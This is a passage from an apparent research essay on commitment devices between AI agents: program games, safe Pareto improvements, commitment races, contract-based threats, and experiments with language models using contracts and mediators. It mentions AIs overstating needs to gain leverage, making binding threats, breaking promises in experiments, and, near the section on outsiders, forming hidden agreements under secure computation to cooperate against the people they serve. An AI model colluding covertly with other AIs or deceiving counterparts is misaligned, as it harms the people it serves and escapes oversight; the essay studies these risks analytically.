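B can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, so it has no reason to accept a probability above 0.5. Swapping the players gives the arrangements that favour B. The efficient outcomes that leave each side at least 1 therefore run from (2.5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 2.5). Each can be an equilibrium by the commitment folk theorem.

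Each AI can therefore write a program that carries out one particular split and defects against any program that doesn't accept it. One such split, "A's plan", gives A 2.25 and B 1.5, and "B's plan" reverses these payoffs. If A submits a program for A's plan and B submits one for the equal split, the programs don't match and both defect.

A might take this risk knowingly. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will give in and submit A's plan, a 40% chance that B will submit the equal plan, and a 10% chance that B will submit its own. Whichever plan A submits, it gets 1 if the plans differ. Its averages are:

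- A's plan: 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.625
- The equal plan: 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4
- B's plan: 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05

A does best to insist on its own plan. If B has the mirror image of these beliefs, it insists too, and each gets 1. Both AIs reason correctly from beliefs that are too optimistic. Their programs read each other perfectly but find no plan in common, and by then neither AI can submit a different program.

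*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives their employers payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, slot 3 gives them 1 each, and failing to agree gives them 0 each. Each assistant thinks the other's program will probably request its own favourite slot but yield to a program that always requests the opposite one. Each therefore submits a program that always requests its own favourite, and the meeting never happens. Both assistants thought this was worthwhile because each program could respond to the other's code.

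### Why an equal split is easier here than elsewhere

Some features of the game with the caps should help the players reach a deal. The equal split treats them alike and gives the largest total, since B loses 2 for every 1 that A gains beyond it. The players also agree on what happens without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a commitment to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma counts as mutually beneficial because people generally accept that both players would otherwise defect.

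Chicken has no such agreed starting point. In the version where players get 4 each if both yield and a player who dares alone gets 5, each player may expect the other to yield. Each then expects to get 5 without a contract, so neither will sign one that gives them 4. A player may also falsely claim to expect 5 to get better terms.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that avoid this argument. The players commit to a new game with the same strategic structure as the old one, in which every outcome is at least as good for both players and some are better. A player who expected to win the old game can still expect to win the new one. In one of their examples, each player loses 2 in a collision instead of 9, and a player who dares alone still gets 5.

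This method doesn't determine a split in the prisoner's dilemma. It first removes actions that are never worth taking, which leaves only mutual defection. Every split from (2.5, 1) to (1, 2.5) is then a safe improvement on (1, 1), so the AIs still have to pick one.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that programs try again when their demands clash. Each program contains a default program and a list of outcomes that it would accept instead. The procedure is:

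1. Each program checks whether the other also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. The programs work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, they compare lists.
4. If the lists overlap, they carry out an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

If the two AIs that insisted on their own plans had both listed the equal plan as acceptable, they would have got 2 each instead of 1. However, A may hesitate to list the equal plan, because if B's list includes both that plan and A's own, A might get 2 instead of 2.25. A's program can therefore base its list on how B's program makes lists, and include the equal plan only if B's program won't accept anything better for A. B's program can do the same.

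DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate, each has reason to accept improvements at least up to the point where every player gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. That payoff is 1 for each assistant, so they would at least meet in slot 3.

For the caps, the guarantee does not improve on mutual defection. A's lowest payoff across efficient outcomes is 0, when A alone cooperates, or 1 if outcomes that A would refuse are excluded. Mutual defection already gives A a payoff of 1. Renegotiation may still help a particular pair of AIs avoid mutual defection, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

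### Overstating a need

An AI may also lie about what it needs. Suppose A values B's cap at 2, as before, but only A knows whether its own cap is worth 1 or 2.2 to it. If it is worth 2.2, A is attached to the cap and would refuse a plain swap, which gives it only 2. It would accept the plan in which B alone cooperates a quarter of the time, since it would then average

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4.2 = 2.55.

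B averages 1.5 from this plan, which is better than keeping its cap. The AIs might therefore agree to a plain swap if A reports that its cap is worth 1, and to the plan that favours A if it reports 2.2. But an A whose cap is worth only 1 will also report 2.2, because the plan that favours it gives it 2.25 instead of the 2 it would get from a swap.

B can foresee this. If it accepts the rule, it always gets 1.5. If it insists on a plain swap, it gets 2 when A's cap is worth only 1 to A. When A is attached to its cap, A refuses and B keeps its own cap, worth 1. Let *h* be the probability that A is attached to its cap. Insisting gives B an average of 2 − *h*, which is more than 1.5 when *h* is less than 1/2. B then insists, and an A that is attached to its cap keeps it, although both sides could have gained.

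In economists' terms, this rule is not incentive compatible, because a player can gain by misreporting. The problem is general. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private valuations can make fully efficient bargaining between a buyer and a seller impossible.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

If A could prove what its cap was worth, the lie would fail. An A attached to its cap would supply the proof, and B could assume that an A without proof had a cap worth 1. In many situations, if parties can prove their private facts, they end up revealing all of them.

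Being able to prove a fact about yourself isn't enough to prevent conflict when the proof exposes something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a division without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer. A strong country 2 rejects the offer, and they fight a war that harms both. Country 2 could admit inspectors to show its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so it keeps them out and the war goes ahead.

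Conditional disclosure would let country 2 admit inspectors only if country 1 had bound itself not to exploit what they found. In the model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices, then decides whether to reveal its owner's private information and how to act. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, a device reveals the information only to the agreed devices. If every player submits the agreed device, the devices all carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player.

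The economist Françoise Forges had proved a folk theorem for commitments under private information, but without disclosure it covered only incentive-compatible outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove that restriction by adding conditional disclosure. Given their private information, the players can then reach any outcome that each expects to be at least as good for it as what it could expect if the others punished it, including every efficient outcome that meets this condition. The rule that failed for the caps would now work, because A's device would reveal what the cap was worth.

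DiGiovanni and Clifton also show that programs can do this without being exact copies, by simulating one another and cooperating outright with a small probability *e*. A player can then gain a little by deviating, at most

*u* × (1/(1 − *e*)² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If *e* is 0.01 and *u* is 3, the limit is about 0.06.

All of this assumes that disclosure is verifiable, meaning that a player may stay silent but can't reveal a false value. Secure computation doesn't guarantee that inputs are true. If the two countries entered their private information into a joint computation that revealed only the division of territory, country 2 would no longer have to expose its weak point. But a weak country 2 could enter "strong", and the computation would correctly give it a generous share. Because the input is hidden, country 1 would also have no chance to notice that it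 was false.

An outside inspector could help by signing a measurement of the army's strength, which the computation would check before using. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and the inspector would see the weak point. An AI's needs are harder to measure. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code but couldn't act outside it. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on something that another AI's device had refused to disclose. They mention secure computation as one way to build the box. Secure computation would keep the copies' findings private, but the copies would still have to be faithful and able to work out from a neural network's weights how much the network values a cap.

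Even truthful AIs need to agree on what their devices should do with the information they share. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that if several efficient outcomes are arguably fair, the AIs must coordinate on one of them or be flexible about which they accept. For example, A and B can still disagree about how much compensation A should get after B knows that A really is attached to its cap.

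## Commitments used to gain advantage

An AI that can bind itself to cooperate can also bind itself to a demand or a threat. This matters in the game of chicken, where, as before, each player gets 4 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

Suppose A visibly commits to daring before B chooses, for example by throwing its steering wheel out of the window. B can now get 0 by daring or 1 by yielding, so it yields and A gets 5. If B had committed first, the payoffs would be reversed.

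If both players commit before either sees what the other has done, they crash. Suppose each must decide at the start, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to daring or to wait. If only one commits, the other yields. If both wait, they play the ordinary game and each tosses a coin, for an average of 2.5. If B commits with probability *c*, A averages

5(1 − *c*)

by committing and

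*c* + 2.5(1 − *c*)

by waiting. These are equal when *c* is 5/7, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits about 71% of the time. Both end up daring 53% of the time, compared with 25% when nobody can commit, and each averages 1.43 instead of 2.5. Both players would be better off without the power to commit.

Going first is also an advantage in the game with the caps. If A goes first with a program that accepts only a split leaving B slightly more than 1, B does best to accept, and A averages almost 2.5. Sun and colleagues report that learning agents have discovered how to propose contracts that give the proposer nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect agents to compete for the first move, perhaps by disrupting the network so that a mediator can't see anyone else's commitments.

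### The commitment-races argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AIs could get caught in a race to make commitments before thinking them through carefully. His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control those who commit later.

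Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about. An agent can therefore commit "first" by committing before it has considered what the others will do, even if it isn't earlier by the clock. This can give it an advantage, because their commitments then can't influence its own. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early, when it knows less.

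Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the AIs meet years later, they go to war.

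The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ considerably. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of a resource, and B can use only 5 of them. The Nash solution gives them 5 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, their demands total 11⅔ units, more than the 10 available, and each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying.

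Kokotajlo expects AIs to find it easier than people do to make threats binding, because an AI can alter its own code, whereas a person can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. He also suggests that reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because their threats could be more devastating. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

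Slow verification adds to the danger. If A can commit in a second but B needs several minutes to verify this, B may make an incompatible commitment in the meantime.

### Resisting, waiting and adding conditions

In an online discussion of the argument, one participant replied that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments would get into such races. Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and B considers $5 fair. If A commits to demanding $6, B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then averages slightly less than the $5 it would get by demanding an even split.

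B could do the same in chicken by yielding to a committed player slightly less than 80% of the time. A would then average slightly less than the 4 it would get if both yielded. B would average about 0.8 instead of 1, so it loses little. This kind of policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If A sincerely thinks that $6 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times out of six.

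B's policy deters A only if A considers it before committing. Critics pointed out that A may have committed early so that the policy couldn't influence its choice. Another participant, who had thought about the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn this answer for one game into a general theory of how to decide. The policy's defender agreed that the policy wasn't derived from first principles.

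A second suggestion was for an AI to delay committing while controlling what it learns. It could study bargaining in general but avoid thinking about what particular opponents might commit to until it has adopted a good policy. It would then know more when it committed, without having exposed itself to anyone's threats. This is hard because a good policy depends on what kinds of opponents the AI will meet. It also leaves the AI without a commitment in the meantime.

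Conditional commitments remove some of the pressure to commit first. Suppose A submits a program for chicken that yields to copies of itself and dares against most others. If B submits the same program, both yield and get 4, even if they commit at the same time. If B sees A's program first, B's best response is to copy it. If B's program always dares, A's program could yield slightly less than 80% of the time, so that B would earn less than by copying. A gives up the chance of getting 5 in return for a much smaller risk of a crash. But the two AIs still need to submit programs that recognise each other.

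Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each player decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what others have decided. Two players who had both committed to daring could notice this and withdraw. They might instead race to confirm first, so the order of those decisions would also need rules.

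### When reading the other program backfires

Being able to read another player's program can be a disadvantage. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. If A always simulates B in chicken, B can safely dare, because A will see this and yield. A gets 1 and B gets 5, just as if B had thrown out its steering wheel.

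Simulation helps when a lack of trust is the only obstacle. In the paper's main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

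The company still sometimes defects because Alice would stop paying for simulations if it never did. Refusing to deal also remains an equilibrium, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

In another example, simulation leaves both players worse off. Two people can start a business that would earn each of them a payoff of 100. The second person would protect their share with a random four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the business goes ahead safely. If the first person can easily simulate the second, however, they can learn the password and steal the money. The second person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

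This result depends on the simulation revealing the outcome of random choices. In Kovařík and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, the simulator learns only the probabilities. A random password would then stay secret, and the paper finds that this kind of simulation can improve welfare where cooperation depends on some privacy. But it can fail to help in games about trust. For example, the company could make its AI defect exactly 20% of the time. Trusting the AI would then bring Alice an average of

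0.8 × $25,000 − 0.2 × $100,000 = $0,

so she would have no reason to pay for a simulation. Two AIs therefore need to decide which parts of their programs to reveal, and revealing more isn't always better for either of them.

### Threats written into contracts

Smart contracts can make threats binding as easily as promises. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for a player to delete some of its own future moves. A player who deletes every alternative to carrying out a threat makes that threat credible, even if carrying it out would be disastrous.

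*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a simple example. B has a coin, which it can keep or give to A. A can then choose whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, B keeps the coin because it knows A wouldn't destroy them both over a coin. But if A first deploys a contract that triggers annihilation unless A gets the coin, B hands it over. Landis and Schwartzbach call this a Stackelberg attack, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which a leading firm commits before its rival.

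B could protect itself with a contract that prevents it from giving the coin away, but only if B deploys it first. If A goes first, it can deploy a contract that threatens annihilation in response to any such defence. Landis and Schwartzbach compare this to the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already arranged to attack if it contains an order to retaliate. That order would then cause an attack instead of preventing one.

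A can threaten B with a contract that requires B to deploy one exact text, which can be checked without analyzing what B's contract does. The text comparison that lets the exact-copy program cooperate safely therefore also lets A dictate B's contract.

In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, going first is never a disadvantage, because the first player can always deploy an empty contract. The players deploy contracts in a fixed order, so they can't both commit to not yielding at the same time. The first player can force the second to accept an outcome if it can threaten the second with something worse.

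Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They examined two escrow systems that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit. Two AIs that rely on deposits to enforce an agreement would therefore need to check whether either side can use the deposit system to exploit the other.

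Checking whether a game is resilient to these attacks is easy for two players who take turns and can see every earlier move, but computationally intractable in general. Resilience also isn't always desirable. The prisoner's dilemma isn't resilient, because conditional commitments can change its outcome from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Conditional commitments make both this cooperation and the attacks possible, so a designer has to restrict which commitments players can make.

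### Promises to pay

A player can also commit to rewarding the other, as donors do when they promise to match other people's gifts to a charity. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that letting two players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to pay each other for cooperating may not get them to cooperate, even when the promises are public, binding and free to make.

In their example, two people each decide whether to contribute to a public good. One contribution is worth 4 to each person, a second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing costs 5. The payoffs are:

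| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. If A stops contributing while B continues, A gets 4 but owes B 2, so it gains nothing. If B doesn't contribute, A gets −1 + 2 = 1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. Contributing is therefore never worse than not contributing, and it is better when the other player doesn't contribute.

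The difficulty comes a step earlier, when the players choose their promises. Suppose B makes the promise above, but A replaces its own with two others:

1. A will return any payment that B makes to it.
2. A will pay B 1.1 if B contributes.

The first promise cancels B's reward for A's contribution. The second makes it worthwhile for B to contribute alone:

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
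| **A contributes** | 0.9, 3.1 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B expects this and contributes, since a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

No other pair of fixed promises can make mutual contribution an equilibrium here. When both players contribute, they share a total of 4, so at least one gets 2 or less. That player can cancel the other's promises in the same way and get almost 3. Jackson and Wilkie explain that players use side payments to change the game to their own advantage, and that this does not necessarily produce the best overall result.

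The failure doesn't affect every prisoner's dilemma. To make B cooperate alone, A has to cover what B loses compared with mutual defection. A profits from deviating if its payoff as the lone defector, minus this payment, exceeds its payoff from mutual cooperation. In the public-good example, the lone defector gets 4 and has to pay just over 1, leaving almost 3. In the game with the caps, the lone defector gets 3 and also has to pay just over 1, leaving slightly less than 2, so the deviation isn't worthwhile and promises to pay 1 for cooperation can sustain the swap.

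Requiring B's consent removes the profitable deviation in the public-good example. If B refuses A's two new promises, B's original promise to pay 2 remains in force. A then has a reason to contribute but B does not, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. B prefers this to the 0.1 it would get by accepting, so it refuses. B turns down the money because A's promise to return B's payments would free A from contributing. A foresees the refusal and has no reason to change its original promise.

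A contract that takes effect only if both sides sign it works even more simply. If A changes the terms, B doesn't sign, and both get 0. The delegation contract and the exact-copy program work this way, because neither cooperates unless both sides choose it. The order of offers matters too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players take turns making binding offers, more efficient outcomes of a certain type survive than when they make them simultaneously.

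### Reducing the cost of a clash

If two AIs might still make incompatible commitments, they could agree in advance to make the result less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two countries that would otherwise fight over territory. The countries could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

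Making a clash less harmful can make it more likely. Suppose A and B replace the crash in chicken with an outcome worth 2 to each. Daring is now better than yielding whatever the opponent does. It gives a player 5 rather than 4 if the opponent yields, and 2 rather than 1 if the opponent dares. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so both players dare and get 2. This is less than the 2.5 they averaged when each tossed a coin to decide whether to dare and risked a real crash.

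*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes a way around this. In its model, each player has a representative, such as an AI, play for it. The players can restrict the representatives' options and also change the payoffs the representatives try to maximise. In chicken, they could tell the representatives to play as if daring together were still worth 0 to each player, when it would now be worth 2. The representatives would toss coins as before and dare together a quarter of the time, so each player's average would rise from 2.5 to 3.

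This is a safe Pareto improvement, so neither player can end up worse off than under the original instructions. The players don't have to estimate how likely their representatives are to clash, but the representatives must treat the new game exactly like the old one, and the players must verify each other's instructions. If A secretly told its representative the true payoffs, the representative would always dare, and if B's representative kept tossing a coin, A would average 3.5 and B only 1.5.

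As with the caps, the players must agree on one improvement, since an outcome worth 3 to A and 1 to B would be as safe as one worth 2 to each. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding a safe improvement is NP-complete under some assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known method is fast for every large game.

In the renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the improvement is part of the program itself. The researchers prove that players who are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation always have a renegotiating program that they like at least as much as their original one. The guarantee that each player gets at least their lowest efficient payoff didn't help with the caps, but it does help in chicken, where that payoff is 1 and a crash gives 0. The researchers also show that the theory can't guarantee more than this minimum.

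The assumption about punishment matters because if B demands more from programs that renegotiate, since a clash with them would do B less harm, A may prefer one that doesn't renegotiate. Safe improvements therefore limit the damage from a commitment race but don't determine who wins. In the discussion of commitment races, one participant suggested putting such safeguards in place early and leaving most other questions of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs.

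### People outside the agreement

An agreement that is good for both players can be bad for everyone else. In the original prisoner's dilemma, defecting means confessing, and the prosecutor wants both prisoners to confess.

Cartels also escape from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $4 per unit, and each can charge $6 or $7. Ten customers will buy at $6 and eight at $7. The shop with the lower price gets all the customers, and they share the customers equally if their prices match. Their profits are:

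| | B charges $7 | B charges $6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $7** | 12, 12 | 0, 20 |
| **A charges $6** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

If both shops submit programs that charge $7 only when the other does too, their combined profit rises from $20 to $24. Eight customers each pay $1 more. If the other two value the product at $6.50, they stop buying it, and each loses the 50 cents they would have gained at the old price of $6. In total, the customers lose $9 and the shops gain $4.

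Customers benefit when members of a cartel secretly undercut one another. They would lose this protection if the members had programs set their prices directly and each member could check those programs. Sun and colleagues list collusive pricing in online marketplaces and at petrol stations among the harms that software agents can cause, but the commitment devices they recommend could make such collusion more reliable.

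Landis and Schwartzbach describe a case from their earlier work on blockchains, in which users pay a miner for space in the next block of transactions. The user who commits first can get its transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. This benefits all the users at the miner's expense.

AIs that can make binding agreements with one another could use these agreements to cooperate against the people they serve. If they made an agreement under secure computation, outsiders might see only the resulting prices or actions and have no direct evidence that the agreement existed.

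## Experiments with AI agents and human players

Cooperation can be an equilibrium without anyone choosing it, so the selection premise also needs evidence about how agents behave. Three studies tested language models. Tewolde and colleagues let the models use mediators and contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had them negotiate agreements in a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had them write programs that read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs. Andreoni and Varian (1999) studied people in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*.

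In all five studies, the experimenters built enforcement into the rules of the game. None of the studies used secure computation, attestation or smart contracts, so they don't test whether cryptography can provide that enforcement.

| Study | What the players chose | What the experimenters guaranteed | Premises tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Mediators, payment contracts, and whether to accept them | Mediators and contracts followed their stated terms | Conditional program, selection |
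| Wyse and colleagues | The terms of a contract | Contract terms took effect, but other promises did not bind | Selection, and control by comparison |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Programs | Each program received the other's real code, and its output was the player's move | Conditional program, selection |
| Duclaux and colleagues | Nothing; programs with higher payoffs spread | Each program's output was the player's move | Verification, selection |
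| Andreoni and Varian | Offers to pay for cooperation | Players paid what they had offered | Selection |

### Language models without a mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the game with the caps.
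- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep one unit or put it in a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally, so each contributed unit returns only half a unit to its owner.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
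- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The actions had labels such as "A0" and "A1", so that the models would have to reason about the payoffs instead of recalling a famous game. This didn't always work. In one transcript, Gemini called the game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and then worked out that defection was dominant.

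The models averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Nearly all of them defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, this earned it an average raw payoff of 0.72, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting.

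These models therefore behaved much as game theory predicts for players who care only about their own points. An AI with other goals might cooperate without any commitment, but then it wouldn't be facing a prisoner's dilemma.

### Adding mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues next gave the models several ways to sustain cooperation, including mediators and contracts. Other researchers had tried contracts between language models in 2023 and 2024, but this was the first study to offer them a mediator. For both mediators and contracts, each model made a proposal and the models voted on the proposals.

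A contract in this study attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. For example, a contract for the game with the caps could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2, which would make cooperation the dominant choice. Against a cooperator, a player would get 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, a player would get 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two payments cancel out.

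The table gives average payoffs. The first two columns of figures combine all four games on the 0-to-1 scale. In the last column, mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

| Mechanism | All games | All games, after simulated competition | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Reputation, with a long record | 0.23 | Not tested | 1.36 |
| Reputation, with a short record | 0.32 | Not tested | 1.41 |
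| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

Mediation and contracts worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the public goods game contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain and mediation 47%. With a mediator, all three players had to delegate to get the full benefit, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

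The quality of the proposals also mattered. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegation an equilibrium. The share was about 22% lower in the other two games.

The researchers checked whether each proposed contract made cooperating never worse than defecting and sometimes better. This was true of 94% of proposals in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, it was true of 83% of Claude's contracts, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

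One good proposal was often enough, since the models could vote for it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. So these models could usually design a suitable conditional commitment and agree to use it, at least when the experimenters had simplified the choice and arranged a vote. Two AIs with no shared voting procedure would find this harder.

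Contracts carry a risk that mediators don't, because they can require payments larger than the gains from cooperation, and reliable enforcement holds players to those payments. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets when everyone keeps their unit. Its results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

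### Simulated competition, repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models scored best. The population began with equal shares of the six models, and those with above-average payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the few cooperators disappeared and the average payoff fell to 0.02. With mediation, contracts or repetition, the models that cooperated badly disappeared and average payoffs rose to 0.99 or more.

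The simulation changes the proportion of each model in the population while keeping each model's behaviour fixed. It suggests that, once reliable commitments exist, competition would favour agents that use them well. The proportions cannot shift in this way in a single encounter between two AIs.

Repetition encouraged cooperation without any binding agreement. After each round, the players had an 80% chance of playing another, and they could see what had happened in the last three rounds. AIs that expect to deal with each other again may gain less from cryptographic commitments.

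Reputation worked less well than repeated play with the same partner. In the reputation setting, the models changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent record. They did worse when the record also covered the partner's past partners. They were also less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment on a related question, in which people tended to give more when they passed help on to someone else than when they repaid the helper.

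Under these mechanisms, the models mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs and by what the other players would rationally do. Another language model classified these explanations, which may not reflect what determined the choices. They are consistent with the results, though, since the same models defected without a mechanism and cooperated with one.

### Promises with and without enforcement

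Wyse and colleagues come closer to testing the control premise, because they compared enforced agreements with promises that players could break. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Of these two colours, one player has only red chips and the other has only blue. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

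In the main version of the game, players can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Keeping a promise means giving up a chip worth 5 points, so a player that has already received all the help it needs does better by breaking its own promise, like the farmer in Hume's example whose corn has already been harvested.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models on 80 boards. Each model played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of the promises that came due, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku and 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Playing against an identical copy was therefore not enough to make an agent trustworthy.

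The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before moving:

- **Tile contract in code.** The players agree on which squares they will pay for, and a language model acting as judge turns the agreement into structured data. The game then makes each payment automatically. A player that can't pay immediately gets a final score of 0.
- **Tile contract in ordinary language.** The players negotiate over the same payments, but the judge rereads their conversation at each move to decide whether the agreement covers it.
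- **Points contract in code.** The players agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reaches the goal.

| Agreement | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both finished | Broken promises outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Tile contract in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Tile contract in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points contract in code | 78% | 62% | 30% |

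Tile contracts in code helped the most. Players made 38% fewer promises outside the contract, because it covered some of the moves that had depended on those promises. They still broke 29% of the outside promises they did make, so the contracts didn't make the models much more honest. This supports the control premise that what matters is whether an agent can defect, not whether it has said it won't.

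Contracts in ordinary language did poorly because they left out some of the help players needed, and players often refused to promise the rest. Contracts of both tile types covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, but on boards where the players needed each other, each needed help with two. Players with contracts in code made up more of the difference with further promises, while those with contracts in ordinary language often declined to, citing the existing contract in 94% of these refusals. With contracts in ordinary language, both players finished only 46% of the time on these boards, compared with 61% when they had no contract. Unreliable enforcement wasn't the cause, since the judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves.

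An AI that overestimates what an agreement covers can therefore be harmed even when the other side keeps the agreement. Code helps by listing exactly which actions are covered, but someone still has to notice what is missing.

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players could swap chips on the spot. On the boards where the players needed each other, they achieved 93% of the highest possible joint score without any contract. Across all boards, adding a tile contract in code raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%, compared with 77% to 89% when players had to rely on promises. In an immediate exchange, a player can't accept help and then refuse to return it. For the same reason, a single order that swaps two digital caps is safer than two separate transfers.

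### Agreements between unequal players

On half of the boards, red could reach the goal alone but blue needed red's help. Red would lose 5 points by giving up one chip, but blue might go from 0 points to more than 20. A contract in which blue gives red 10 points for reaching the goal would then leave both better off.

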